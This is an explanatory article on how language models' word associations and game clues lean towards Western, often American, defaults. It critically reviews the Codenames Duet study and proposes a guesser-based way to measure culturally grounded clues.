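# Western-centred word associations in language models: how they show in generated clues and how to measure them

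## Word associations and what a Western default is

A word association is a link between two words in which one brings the other to mind, as "salt" brings "pepper". Some associations hold in many countries and others mainly in one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn both kinds from their training text. When a model must choose a single association, for instance to give a one-word clue in a guessing game, it may choose one that works mainly for people in North America or Western Europe.

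In a game where a player may say only one word to get a partner to pick "pancake" from several words on the table, "stack" is a reasonable clue for an American. If the partner is Indian and "queue" is also on the table, it may well lead to the wrong word. In *Demographic-Aware Word Associations* (2017), Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea asked people in the United States and India for the first word that came to mind on reading each of about 300 English words. After "stack", Americans most often wrote "pile", "book" and "pancake", while Indians most often wrote "book", "queue" and "pile". The most common answers to "cheese" were "cracker", "swiss" and "cheddar" among Americans, and "pizza", "butter" and "bread" among Indians.

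Psychologists call the word that people read in a word association survey the cue, and the word they answer with the response. Association norms are tables that show how many people gave each response to each cue. A guessing game works in much the same way. The clue giver offers a clue, which serves as the cue, hoping it will bring the target word to the guesser's mind. This depends on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that two people share and can rely on when they communicate. Unlike someone answering a survey, the guesser chooses from a given set of words, so a clue with a weak link to the target can still succeed if no other word fits better. Researchers can use norms to predict whether a clue will work, but they need guessers to confirm it.

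To measure how far American and Indian word associations diverge, Garimella and colleagues compared each respondent's answers with everyone else's. An answer was among the ten most common in the respondent's own country about 80% of the time, but among the other country's ten only 50 to 56% of the time. A computer program had chosen a third of the survey's words as ones that Americans and Indians use differently, which widens the gap. But the gap remained for 99 words from a standard list published in 1910, with matches of 77 to 82% for the respondent's own country and 55 to 60% for the other.

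### How a model arrives at one clue

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. So a model giving a clue has, in effect, a list of candidates with a probability for each, and the player sees only one of them.

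How the software picks is therefore important. A setting called temperature, written T, divides the scores before they become probabilities. If a candidate has probability p at temperature 1, its chance at temperature T is

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all candidates).

Suppose there are only two candidates, one based on an American link with a probability of 60% and one based on a link from elsewhere with 40%. At temperature 1, the American clue comes up 60% of the time. At 0.5, the formula squares both numbers, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and the American share rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 69%. At 0.3 it is 79%. If the software always takes the likeliest candidate, which is the formula's limit as T approaches zero, the share is 100%. Players then never see the other clue, even though the model still gives it a 40% probability. Raising the temperature above 1 narrows the gap, but no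 temperature puts the other clue ahead, and at 2 the American clue still comes up 55% of the time.

Real associations are usually more spread out than this. Garimella and colleagues found that, on the standard list, the most common response to a word came from 24% of respondents on average. A clue giver that always used the most common response would leave out the responses of about three in four people.

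Some models come close to doing that, even at temperature 1. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) compared three open models with the Small World of Words, a large collection of English association norms in which about 100 people responded to each cue. They gave each model 490 of the cues, 100 times each, and looked at the first response. People gave 30 different responses to "beach", and 47% of people answered "sand", a share known as the associative strength of the pair. Qwen2.5-32B answered "sand" all 100 times.

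Average number of different first responses per cue, over 100 answers:

| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| People (no temperature) | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Changing the temperature hardly affects Qwen's answers because its top candidate is so much more probable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to one "prototypical" person who always gives the popular answer. At temperature 2, Mistral's answers are almost as varied as those of a crowd of people, but many of the extra answers are ones that few people anywhere would give, so they are not much use to a guesser from an overlooked region. On a scale of how popular a response is among people, Mistral's average falls from 1.50 at temperature 1 to 0.63 at temperature 2, compared with 1.67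 for human answers.

The three models are small by current standards and differ in many ways besides size, so they are not enough to conclude that larger models are always narrower. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews wider evidence of narrowing, including work on "mode collapse", the tendency of a model to return to a small range of answers. It reports that separately trained models also tend to produce similar answers, so switching to another model may not produce a different clue.

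None of this shows which country's associations are strongest in the models, because the comparison with human norms pooled English speakers from everywhere. Showing that requires norms that separate respondents by origin, which Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used in *From Word to World*. They found that the associations of two models came closest to those of Americans when the prompt mentioned no culture. A model's default output is what it produces when the prompt names no country, culture or audience. A default is Western-centred if it comes from North America or Western Europe, or works better for people there. Researchers who had models play the word game Codenames Duet in 2023 called such clues "Euro-centric", though many of the best examples are American.

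### What stands in for culture

Researchers cannot measure culture directly, so they use proxies. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined "culture". Of 90 papers, 37 used geographical region, often a country, as a proxy and 35 used language, with 17 using both.

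Country is a convenient category, but it hides most of the variation among the people who live there. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that roughly 80% of the variation lay within countries. They suggest that occupation and social class may distinguish cultures better than borders do. Country may matter more for word associations than for values reported on a questionnaire. Garimella and colleagues could tell from a person's whole set of answers whether that person was in India or the United States 94% of the time. This is compatible with wide variation within countries, because slight tendencies add up over dozens of words. One answer reveals little, since "book" follows "stack" in both countries, so nationality is a fairly weak hint when giving a single clue to a single guesser.

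Grouping people by language has the opposite problem, because it combines places that differ. The American and Indian respondents all wrote in English. Spanish norms link "accordion" with "tango", while English norms link it with "polka", according to earlier work described in *Conceptual Representation in Bilinguals* (Matsuki, 2018). Yet tango comes from Argentina and Uruguay, two of some twenty countries where Spanish is an official language. There is also direct evidence that such links come more from living somewhere than from knowing the language. *Understanding semantic accents in Japanese–English bilinguals* (Matsuki, Hino and Jared, 2020) tested how strongly people connect words with features specific to Japan or Canada, and found that changes in the strength of those connections depended more on immersion in the second culture than on skill in the second language.

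Models, too, infer only part of the cultural context from the language of a prompt. *CULEMO* (2025) tests whether models can tell how people in different countries would feel about an event. When the prompt also named the country, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 21% on Hindi prompts but only 1% on Spanish prompts.

A third option is to take a group of survey respondents as the culture. Association norms do this, and their answers come from actual people, but they leave out everyone who did not take part. The Indian respondents of Garimella and colleagues were people who do paid online tasks in English, so they did not represent India as a whole, and some of the difference from Americans could reflect how they use English rather than what they know. Dai and colleagues merged Australia and New Zealand into one group because each had few respondents. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire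 Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 tests of culture in language models and found the same weaknesses throughout. The tests relied on a handful of annotators to represent a whole people, used questionnaires that reduce a judgement to a rating, and took material from Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban. They want test designers to record disagreement within a group instead of settling it by majority vote. This is easy enough for word associations, because norms already keep the minority answers.

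Studies also define "the West" differently. Dai and colleagues describe the default as Western, "notably" American, and keep Britain and Oceania as separate groups. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) group France with Turkey, Russia and Bengali speakers as local cultures that an American default may override. Other studies in Dhingra's review refer to "Anglocentric" output, or to the norms of the United States and Protestant Europe. Adilazuarda and colleagues say that treating the West as one culture is sociologically problematic but useful in practice for showing what models leave out.

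Word associations give some support to both halves of that judgement. Garimella and colleagues describe a 1961 comparison of English, French, German and Italian speakers, in which the most common responses matched in almost half the cases for any pair of languages and differed in the rest. Speakers of the same language also differ. Dai and colleagues report that, given the word "red", British respondents tend towards "see red" and Australians towards "red tape". "Western-centred" is therefore a label for a broad tendency, and a clue that fits it may work for someone in Ohio but puzzle someone in Lyon. If a study compared only Americans with others, its result applies to Americans and not necessarily to other Westerners.

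### Three things called bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least three different faults. A model may have a skewed default, meaning it knows several associations for a word but keeps offering the one from a dominant culture. It may know less about some regions, so that it has no good local association to offer. Or it may produce hostile stereotypes, such as by tying a nationality to crime.

A model can default to a Western answer even when it can produce the local one. Pumpkins are typically orange in North America and green in Japan. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap, and they measured it with questions that had an American and a local answer, such as which of two first names is more likely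 "here". For Turkey, for example, the explicit version was in English and included a line such as "I live in Turkey", while the implicit version was in Turkish and named no country. The gap is the explicit score minus the implicit score. It was above 10 percentage points for most of the models and reached 68 in the worst case, a small multilingual model working in Bengali.

This is why a default answer is poor evidence of ignorance, a point that Adilazuarda and colleagues also make. Showing that a model lacks knowledge requires naming the place in the question and still getting a wrong answer. Even then, the language of the question can make the result misleading. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares questions about local culture with general questions, each asked in English and in the local language, across about 80 models and 13 locales. The general questions measure how much worse a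 model performs in a language it handles less well. After adjusting for that loss, the paper finds that local languages gave better access to local knowledge in nearly all settings. Poor scores in a local language often reflected weak language skills rather than missing facts.

A skewed default and missing knowledge need different fixes. If the target is "cracker", which in India commonly means a firework, a model with a skewed default offers the clue "cheese" to everybody but switches to "firework" once it is told that the guesser is Indian. Naming a country or culture in the prompt is called cultural prompting. It will not help a model that does not know the Indian meaning. That model needs better training or an outside source of information.

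Hostile stereotypes are a separate problem, measured by tests such as BBQ, which checks for stereotyped answers to questions about social groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues class such tests as "culture-as-bias" and tests of local foods, holidays and customs as "culture-as-knowledge". The clue "stack" for "pancake" isn't hostile, so a model could pass every stereotype test and still give it to every player in Delhi. The faults that matter for clues are the skewed default and the uneven knowledge. Stereotypes matter mainly because they can be a side effect of correcting these faults. Veselovsky and colleagues found that stories were more stereotyped when the prompt named the country.

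## The Codenames Duet experiment that called some clues Euro-centric

*Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the label "Euro-centric" for a model's clues. The paper mainly tests whether facts about a player, such as age, country or political views, make it easier for a model to predict that player's moves in a word game. It mentions Western associations only once, in an appendix. The study still deserves a close look because it collected thousands of clues from people whose backgrounds were recorded, and because its results are weaker evidence about nationality than the label suggests.

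### The game and its players

Codenames Duet is a two-player version of the party game Codenames. Both players see the same board of 25 words, and each has a private map. In the study, each map marked nine words as goals, three as words to avoid and 13 as neutral. The two maps differ, so a goal word for one player may be a word to avoid for the other. The players win together if each finds all of the partner's goal words. They lose immediately if either picks a word the partner's map marks to avoid.

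On each turn, the clue giver chooses one or more goal words as targets and sends the guesser a one-word clue and the number of targets. The guesser then picks words from the board, and the players swap roles. Shaikh and colleagues also had both players type a short reason for each clue and guess, such as "a car is a mode of transport" for the clue "transport" and the target "car". These reasons record the link each player had in mind.

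The paper illustrates a misunderstanding with one British and one American player. The clue giver wants the guesser to pick "fall" and "drop", and gives the clue "slip". The guesser thinks of a slip of paper and picks "receipt" and "check". The example is probably invented, since "receipt" is not among the words the study used. Both players are Westerners, so a test that treated the West as one culture would miss this kind of misunderstanding.

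Shaikh and colleagues chose ambiguous words to get varied answers. They started with the 400 words of the published game and kept the nouns that have at least two senses in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then ranked these nouns by how concrete people had rated them in an earlier survey and took the 100 most abstract. The list includes "match", "bond", "pitch" and "charge". Clues for such words probably fail more often than clues for ordinary ones. The list also includes "leprechaun", "centaur" and "opera", for which many natural clues are European regardless of who gives them.

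The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They watched a video of the rules and passed a quiz, and the game site then paired them automatically. A game took about 17 minutes and paid $2.50. 153 people played 794 games with 7,703 turns. Most clues had one target, and the average was 1.24. Pairs won 199 games and lost 595. Some players left before the end, and the researchers kept only games of at least seven turns.

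Of the 153 players, 124 (about 81%) were from the United States, 12 from India, eight from Brazil, three from Britain and two from Canada. The rest were single players from countries such as Indonesia, France and South Africa. These figures do not add up to 153, and the paper's conclusion gives the number of players as 156. Most players were white. Many games were lost, but Shaikh and colleagues do not report whether pairs from different countries lost more often than pairs from the same country.

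### How the models used a player's background

All players gave their age, their country of origin and whether English was their native language. Longer surveys covered three areas:

- further demographic facts, such as education, race and marital status
- personality, measured with ten questions
- moral outlook, meaning political leaning and how much a person weighs care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when judging right and wrong

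Shaikh and colleagues call all these facts sociocultural priors. In 54% of games both players had completed every survey, and in the rest only one had.

The researchers gave this information to T5 and BART, two language models that turn one text into another. T5 has 220 million parameters, the numbers set during training, and BART has 140 million. Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three models that Rodriguez and colleagues compared with human norms, is over 30 times the size of T5. Shaikh and colleagues used small models because they had limited computing power, and called for tests on larger ones such as GPT-3.

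The researchers fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on recorded turns, then had them predict what people did in other turns rather than play the game. To predict a clue, a model received the words to avoid, the remaining neutral words and the targets that the human clue giver had chosen, and wrote a one-word clue. To add background, the researchers turned each survey answer into a short label such as "age: 22", or "None" if the answer was missing, and put both players' labels before the board words. They trained a separate version of each model for each set of background facts, and one with no background.

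The version with no background had learned from clues that came mostly from Americans, so it isn't equivalent to a chatbot answering a plain request. T5's original training text, a huge collection of English web pages called C4, also leaned towards the United States. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that 51.3% of those pages were on servers in the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many. Server location is a rough guide to who wrote a page, since many sites use data centres abroad, but the imbalance is large. A Western-centred clue from T5 could come from the web text, the American players or both, and the study's results can't show which.

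### How well background predicted clues

Shaikh and colleagues scored each clue by comparing it with the one the human player gave on the same turn. The first score, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. Since each clue is one word, this is in effect the percentage of exact matches.

The second score gives credit for near misses. It uses fastText, a tool that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. For the vectors a and b of two words, the cosine similarity is

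cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of the vector. Words that appear in similar contexts score close to 1 and unrelated words close to 0. The paper multiplies the result by 100.

Both scores measure how closely the model imitates one person, not whether a guesser would find the target. Many different clues can work for the same target. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) says that Codenames Duet has too many possible clues to list and compare with an exact standard. Under exact match, a generic clue that works in every country gets no credit if the human chose another word, while a Western-centred clue gets full credit if the human was an American who chose the same one.

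Scores for predicting clues, by the background facts given to the model:

| Background given | T5, exact match | BART, exact match | T5, similarity | BART, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 23.00 | 40.38 | 40.97 |
| Age, country, native English | 25.47 | 20.64 | 42.91 | 38.91 |
| Longer demographic survey | 25.74 | 21.45 | 42.07 | 39.45 |
| Personality | 24.13 | 23.32 | 41.00 | 41.49 |
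| Moral outlook | 26.54 | 23.59 | 43.31 | 41.39 |
| Everything | 26.27 | 24.40 | 44.03 | 41.60 |

The models matched a person's clue nearly a quarter of the time, a fair result for such small models. A clue picked at random from the training games matched 0.08% of the time. Every kind of background information improved T5's score. Moral outlook helped most, raising exact matches from 23.86% to 26.54%, or about one extra match in every 37 clues.

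BART's results are less consistent. Its score fell from 23.00 to 20.64 when it received the player's age, country and whether they were a native English speaker, and to 21.45 with the longer demographic survey, which asked for continent instead of country. Averaged over the two models, the smaller set of facts lowered the exact-match score by 0.4 points and the larger one raised it by 0.2, so demographic facts made almost no difference. Shaikh and colleagues write that background improved performance on all their tasks, which is true of the best set of facts for each task but not of every set or of both models.

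T5 did slightly worse when given all the facts about the players at once than when given only their moral outlook. The researchers suspect that the facts overlap. For example, political leaning correlates with certain moral views. A model can then pick up chance patterns in the training games that do not hold for other players.

Chance could also explain part of the gains. The researchers used 80% of the clue givers for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. The test therefore covered about 15 people, and roughly 770 clues if everyone took a similar number of turns. T5's best improvement would then be about 20 clues. A random draw of 15 players from this group would contain about 12 Americans, one Indian and perhaps one Brazilian. The researchers call the improvement significant in the abstract, but they report only averages over five runs, with no error bars or significance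 test for the models' scores. But all five versions of T5 with background beat the version without it, which would be less likely if background had no effect.

### Predicting guesses and misunderstandings

Demographic facts were more useful for predicting what the guesser would pick after seeing the clue than for predicting the clue itself. Adding only age, country and whether the player was a native English speaker raised T5's score from 64.96 to 67.25 and BART's from 63.30 to 65.18, though the same facts lowered BART's score for clues. A guess is easier to predict than a clue because the model can choose from the words on the board.

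Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict if the guesser would pick the intended word. Three other small models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) were given the target, the clue and the clue giver's reason. They were scored on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and here gives 0.50 for random guessing. All three models scored 0.57 without background information. Adding personality raised RoBERTa to 0.67, the best result, but adding age, country and native English lowered all three models to between 0.52 and 0.55. Adding all the background information, including country, left BERT at 0.57 and raised RoBERTa to 0.65 and XLNet to 0.63. Of all the tasks, this one comes closest to testing whether a clue fails because two people have different backgrounds, but the scores show no clear effect of nationality.

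A model can make better predictions without having learned anything about a group. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how individual Americans would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose ratings were in the training data, but the gain for new people was negligible. Among the people already seen in training, the gain came mainly from those with a rare combination of these traits, which in effect identified them as individuals.

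Shaikh and colleagues kept each clue giver's clues entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they do not mention doing the same for guessers. Players swap roles after every turn, so a guesser in the test set could have given clues in the training set. However, White, Pandey and Pan (2024), who later used the same data in *Communicate to Play*, describe the players in the two sets as different. If some players did appear in both, part of the improvement in predicting guesses may come from recognising individual players.

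### One hundred clues examined by hand

Shaikh and colleagues examined 100 clues that a model had produced with background facts to see what went wrong. They compared each clue with the human player's clue and with the one from the version without those facts.

| Result | Number of clues |
|---|---|
| Same as the clue without background | 43 |
| More specific than the human clue | 20 |
| Less specific than the human clue | 13 |
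| About as specific, such as the human clue with a different ending | 18 |
| Unrelated to the human clue | 6 |

The groups add up to 100, and none of them is for clues that matched the human one. Either the researchers sampled only wrong clues, or some of the 43 unchanged clues were right.

In 37 of the 43 unchanged cases, both players were white or from North America. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the model ignores background facts that are typical of its training data. This would fit a Western default, because if a model already gives clues that suit Americans, telling it that both players are American should change nothing.

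But most pairs in the data were like this anyway. The paper reports that 126 of the 153 players came from the United States or Canada. If the site paired people at random and everyone played equally often, both players would be North American in about two thirds of pairs. That would be 29 of the 43 cases, and counting white players from other places would raise the number. So 37 is only somewhat more than chance would produce. Interpreting it properly would require the same count for the other 57 clues, which the paper does not give.

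The 33 clues that were too specific or not specific enough raise the same problem. One model wrote "guevara" where the person had written "overthrow", and "supernatural" for "monster". In 21 of the 33 cases, the clue giver and guesser differed in race or country, and Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the model misjudged their common ground. But about a third of randomly matched pairs would differ in country alone, and others in race. It is hard to say whether 21 is high without knowing how common such pairs were among the other clues. Specificity is also relative to the clue that one person gave, and "supernatural" might well have led the guesser to the right word.

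### The remark about Euro-centric clues

The appendix lists five sets of targets with the clues a model gave with and without background. Shaikh and colleagues call some of the clues without background "euro-centric" and name two, "nasa" for the target "space" and "war" for "revolution" and "king" together.

The researchers do not define "Euro-centric" or count how many clues it applies to, and the list does not give the players' nationalities. Nobody from India or Brazil rated the clues, and no guesser tried them. It is reasonable for an appendix to mention something the researchers noticed in their examples, but this does not show how often a model prefers Western associations.

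Other examples in the paper show a different pattern. For the target "match", a model wrote the generic clue "game" without background on the players and "cricket" with it, so the background made the clue depend more on a particular culture.

The scores don't settle the matter either, because Shaikh and colleagues always grouped country with age and native language and never varied it alone. About four in five players were American, so knowing a player's country rarely gave a model new information. Political views varied much more, with 57% of players describing themselves as liberal and 39% as conservative, so it is not surprising that moral outlook was the most useful set of facts for T5. This does not mean that morals matter more than nationality for word associations in general. Garimella and colleagues surveyed both Americans and Indians, so they were much better placed to detect a national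 difference.

The gain from moral outlook may largely reflect differences among Americans. For the target "accident", a model's clue could be "death" or "lucifer" depending on the background it received. The difference is cultural in a broad sense, but it would not help anyone decide whether a clue works for players in Delhi.

The experiment supports a more modest claim, that facts about the players helped T5 predict their clues and helped both T5 and BART predict their guesses, at least with these players and words. *Consistency Without Alignment* summarises the study the same way. In *Codenames Duet*, an article from the University of Southern California, Alvarado (2023) quotes one of the researchers, Fred Morstatter, as calling the game "only a starting point". Morstatter also notes that the study covered only English.

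Shaikh and colleagues list other limits. They used only 100 words, and their models did not reason about how a guesser would interpret a clue. They also relied on automatic scores and their own reading of examples, with no outside judges. They explain that a judge's culture would affect the verdict, and that finding judges who match each player may be too difficult. The lack of human guessers is the most serious gap for studying a Western default, since "nasa" is a poor clue for "space" only if some guessers do not make the connection.

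## Telling generic, Western-centred and culturally grounded clues apart

Shaikh and colleagues print eight examples in which a model gave one clue without facts about the players and another with those facts. For five of these, they also print the human player's clue.

| Target | Without background | With background | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| space | nasa | galaxy | universe |
| revolution, king | war | guevara | overthrow |
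| check | mate | inspect | examine |
| pass, check | overtake | poker | go |
| compound | wall | house | together |
| match | game | cricket | – |
| bond | connection | james | – |
| undertaker | funeral | wrestler | – |

Shaikh and colleagues call two clues Euro-centric, and "nasa" fits the label better than the other. It refers to a US agency, though "American" would be a more accurate label. The clue generated with background information, "galaxy", requires no knowledge of any country. Here the background information made the clue more general, although the researchers present their examples as showing that it makes clues more specific.

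"War" is hardly Western-centred, since most of the world has had wars, kings and revolutions. The researchers may have been thinking of European revolts against kings. When given background, the model wrote "guevara", after the Argentine who fought in the Cuban revolution. That clue is more specific than "war" and less European, though it is a poor hint for "king". The researchers counted it as too specific, yet they present "cricket", "james" and "wrestler" as successes because these clues rely on shared cultural knowledge.

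The clue "mate" for "check" comes from chess, which makes it more specific than "inspect". But people play chess all over the world and "checkmate" goes back to Persian, so the clue is not obviously Western.

The model switched from "overtake" to the more specific clue "poker" when it was given background. This fits the rule that background makes clues more specific, but Shaikh and colleagues call it an exception. They suspect that the average player does not connect "pass" and "check" with poker, which led to a more generic clue. That explanation would make sense only if the model had switched from "poker" to "overtake". "Overtake" is not neutral either, since drivers in Britain and India overtake other cars while Americans usually pass them.

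When given no background, the model wrote "wall" as the clue for "compound". Indians commonly call the wall around a property a compound wall, so this default clue may work best in India.

In the last three examples, background replaced an ordinary word with an English sport, a British film hero and an American wrestler. All three are also popular in India. An Indian wrestling fan might connect "undertaker" with "wrestler" more readily than with "funeral", because Hindu families traditionally arrange cremations themselves.

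Background made the clue more specific in five of the eight examples and less specific in two, and it made little difference for "compound". None of this shows whether the clues became more or less Western.

### How specific a clue is and whose knowledge it needs

The label "Euro-centric" mixes how specific a clue is, meaning how narrow a thing it refers to, with whose knowledge a guesser needs to get from the clue to the target. The survey by Garimella and colleagues includes a specific association shared by two countries and an ordinary one that ranked high in only one of them. "Rover" was among the three most common responses to "range" in both India and the United States, although Range Rover is a British make of car. The most common Indian response to "health" was "wealth", which was not among the top three American responses of "good", "sick" and "care".

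Designers of language model tests have rules for deciding whether a question depends on culture. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), annotators marked a question as needing cultural knowledge only if nobody could answer it correctly without that knowledge, so a passing mention of a culture was not enough. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) gives instructions for sorting exam questions by whether the answer would stay the same wherever the question is asked.

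Both rules are useful for a first look at a clue, but they depend on what the annotator knows. Someone who has never heard of a compound wall would mark "wall" as odd rather than Indian. The rules also only assign categories, while a clue can work for 90% of people in one country and 60% in another. Researchers need guessers from both countries to measure that difference.

### A definition based on guesses

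Suppose people in several regions see the same board and the same clue. For region r, clue c and target t, the success rate is

S_r(c, t) = guessers in region r who pick t ÷ all guessers in region r who see c

This gives a working definition of the three terms:

- A generic clue has a high success rate that is about the same in every region.
- A culturally grounded clue has a high success rate in one region and a clearly lower one elsewhere.
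- A Western-centred default is a clue that a model gives when the prompt names no region, and that has its highest success rate in the West.

The first two terms describe a clue, while whether a clue is a Western-centred default also depends on the prompt. "Stack" for "pancake" is a good clue if the prompt identifies the guesser as American, but a Western-centred default if the prompt has no information about the guesser.

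The figures below are invented to show how the definition works. They assume 100 guessers in each country.

| Clue and target (invented figures) | United States | Britain | India | Brazil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| galaxy, space | 88% | 87% | 86% | 85% | generic |
| nasa, space | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | generic |
| stack, pancake | 80% | 55% | 30% | 20% | grounded in the United States |
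| cricket, match | 30% | 85% | 90% | 20% | grounded in Britain and India |
| together, compound | 25% | 27% | 26% | 25% | weak everywhere |

With these figures, "nasa" would be a generic clue even though it names an American agency, and it would work slightly better than "galaxy" in all four countries. The six-point gap between Americans and Brazilians could easily be chance, with only 100 guessers in each country. If the real success rate in Brazil were 50%, "nasa" would be Western-centred instead, and no one could tell which is true just by reading the clue.

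Giving each clue a single score makes it easier to compare many clues. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, score a sentence by estimating how common its content is in one culture and subtracting the average for the other cultures. The same subtraction works for success rates. In the United States, "stack" scores 45 points, which is 80 minus the average of 55, 30 and 20, while "nasa" scores 4 and "together" scores minus 1. A score near zero can mean that a clue works everywhere or that it works nowhere, so the score is useful only alongside the success rates.

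Ohashi and Iyatomi got their estimates from language models instead of people, which is much cheaper. They tested the method on 200 sentences about Japanese culture and 200 general ones, and measured how often a cultural sentence scored higher than a general one. With Llama 3.1 Swallow, a model specialised in Japanese, this happened about 95% of the time, compared with 84% when they asked the model how specific each sentence was. With gpt-oss-20b, the best of the five models, both methods reached about 96%. The method could quickly pick out clues that deserve a proper test. It can't replace guessers, because a model that overestimates how widely people know an American link would score that link as generic. Ohashi and Iyatomi acknowledge that their scores inherit the model's biases.

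### Separating culture from language skill

A clue can have a low success rate in one country without being culturally grounded. Guessers there may know less English or have less practice with word games, and so do worse on every clue.

Exam designers face the same problem. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) describes their solution, differential item functioning. Under a 1979 definition, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever group they belong to. For clues, this means comparing Americans and Indians who are equally good at the game overall.

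Results can be uneven even where culture should not matter. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied the method to language models that answered the same questions in English and other languages. On a set of maths problems, an average of 48% of questions were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English, after allowing for overall differences. Although the test takers were models rather than people, the result suggests that not every uneven clue is a cultural one.

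*The Masked Advantage* uses general questions to correct for language skill, and the same correction works for clues. In the invented figures, Americans do 50 points better than Indians on "stack". If they also did 10 points better on clues that need no local knowledge, subtracting those 10 points would leave 40 as the cultural part.

The correction only works if the clues used for comparison are neutral. Suppose cultural content makes every clue in a test work 20 points better for Americans. Researchers who match guessers by their total scores would then mistake those 20 points for a difference in ability and find no bias. They need to choose the neutral clues separately, for instance with the question from *INCLUDE-2.0*, and have people from each region check them.

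### Difficult cases

"White" is an everyday word, but as a clue for "wedding" it depends on culture. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses wedding dresses as an example of something familiar everywhere that differs between countries. The dress is usually white in American weddings and red in traditional Chinese and Indian ones. White is also a colour of mourning in India, so if "funeral" is on the board, "white" may lead an Indian guesser to the wrong word.

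The success rate for "white" may still be fairly even between Indian and American guessers, because many Indians have seen white weddings in films and could pick "wedding" if nothing else on the board fits. "White" would then count as generic under the definition even though it reflects a Western custom. Fewer Americans may know that "red" suits an Indian wedding. The definition measures whether a clue works for people, not whether their customs appear in clues. A model that always chose "white" over "red" could work well enough for Indian guessers while leaving out their weddings, so researchers who care about representation need to count separately how often each group's customs appear.

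A model's default may not be Western, so it needs to be measured. When Yin and colleagues removed the country from their prompts, most of the 11 multilingual models they tested gave answers that matched India well and the United States poorly. For staple foods, one of their topics, they found that "rice" appears with "staple food" 1,040 times in English Wikipedia, while "bread" does so only 33 times. These models are old and small, and the test covered only 16 topics, so the result may not hold for current models.

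Dividing the world into the West and the rest can hide differences between countries, as the clue "cricket" for "match" shows. In the invented figures, its average success rate is 57.5% for the United States and Britain and 55% for India and Brazil. These averages are nearly equal, yet the clue fails for most Americans and most Brazilians. Researchers should therefore look at each country before they combine any. "Cricket" is most accurately described as a clue grounded in several countries with a shared history, including Britain and much of South Asia.

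The choice of comparison countries matters too. India's score for "cricket" is only 5 points compared with Britain, but 65 compared with the United States and Brazil. Ohashi and Iyatomi found a similar effect with their Japanese sentences. With Swallow, the median score was 0.33 when the comparison countries were China, South Korea and the United States, but 0.93 when Brazil and France replaced China and South Korea. The change was smaller with gpt-oss, from 0.70 to 0.82. Ohashi and Iyatomi see this as an advantage, because users can decide how specific to a country something must be to count as local. In a test of clues, it also lets researchers pick countries that give the result they want, so they should name the countries before collecting any guesses.

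Even one country can be too large a unit for judging whether a clue is culturally grounded. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs. Of the 132 questions with a clear answer in every region, only 52 (39%) had the same answer in all five. For example, people in the North, West and Centre said that shops most often offer discounts at Diwali, while those in the East named Durga Puja. The 39% may be too low, because the researchers recruited only five people per region and strictly counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Still, a clue that works well in one part of India could look weak in a national average.

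Madhusudan and colleagues also had eight models choose between regional answers without telling them which region each answer came from. All eight chose answers from Central and North India more often than chance. A model told that its guesser is Indian might therefore replace an American default with a North Indian one, which may not help someone in Kolkata.

Clichés are also hard to classify, because a clue can be about one culture and work best in another. "Curry" for "India" may work better in Britain, where people use the word for Indian food in general, than in India, where people more often name a particular dish. The clue would then be Western-centred by the definition, even though it is about India. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) found a similar split when they asked people in each region and people in North America which stereotypes about nationalities were common.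 The two groups often recognised different ones.

Some clichés are familiar to both insiders and outsiders. In Jha and colleagues' study, all three European and all three North American annotators recognised "gangsters" as a stereotype of Italians. As a clue for "Italian", it might work equally well in both regions and count as generic. Jha and colleagues asked the annotators only whether a stereotype was common, not whether they agreed with it. A guesser can likewise pick the right word while finding the clue insulting, so offence has to be checked separately from success rates.

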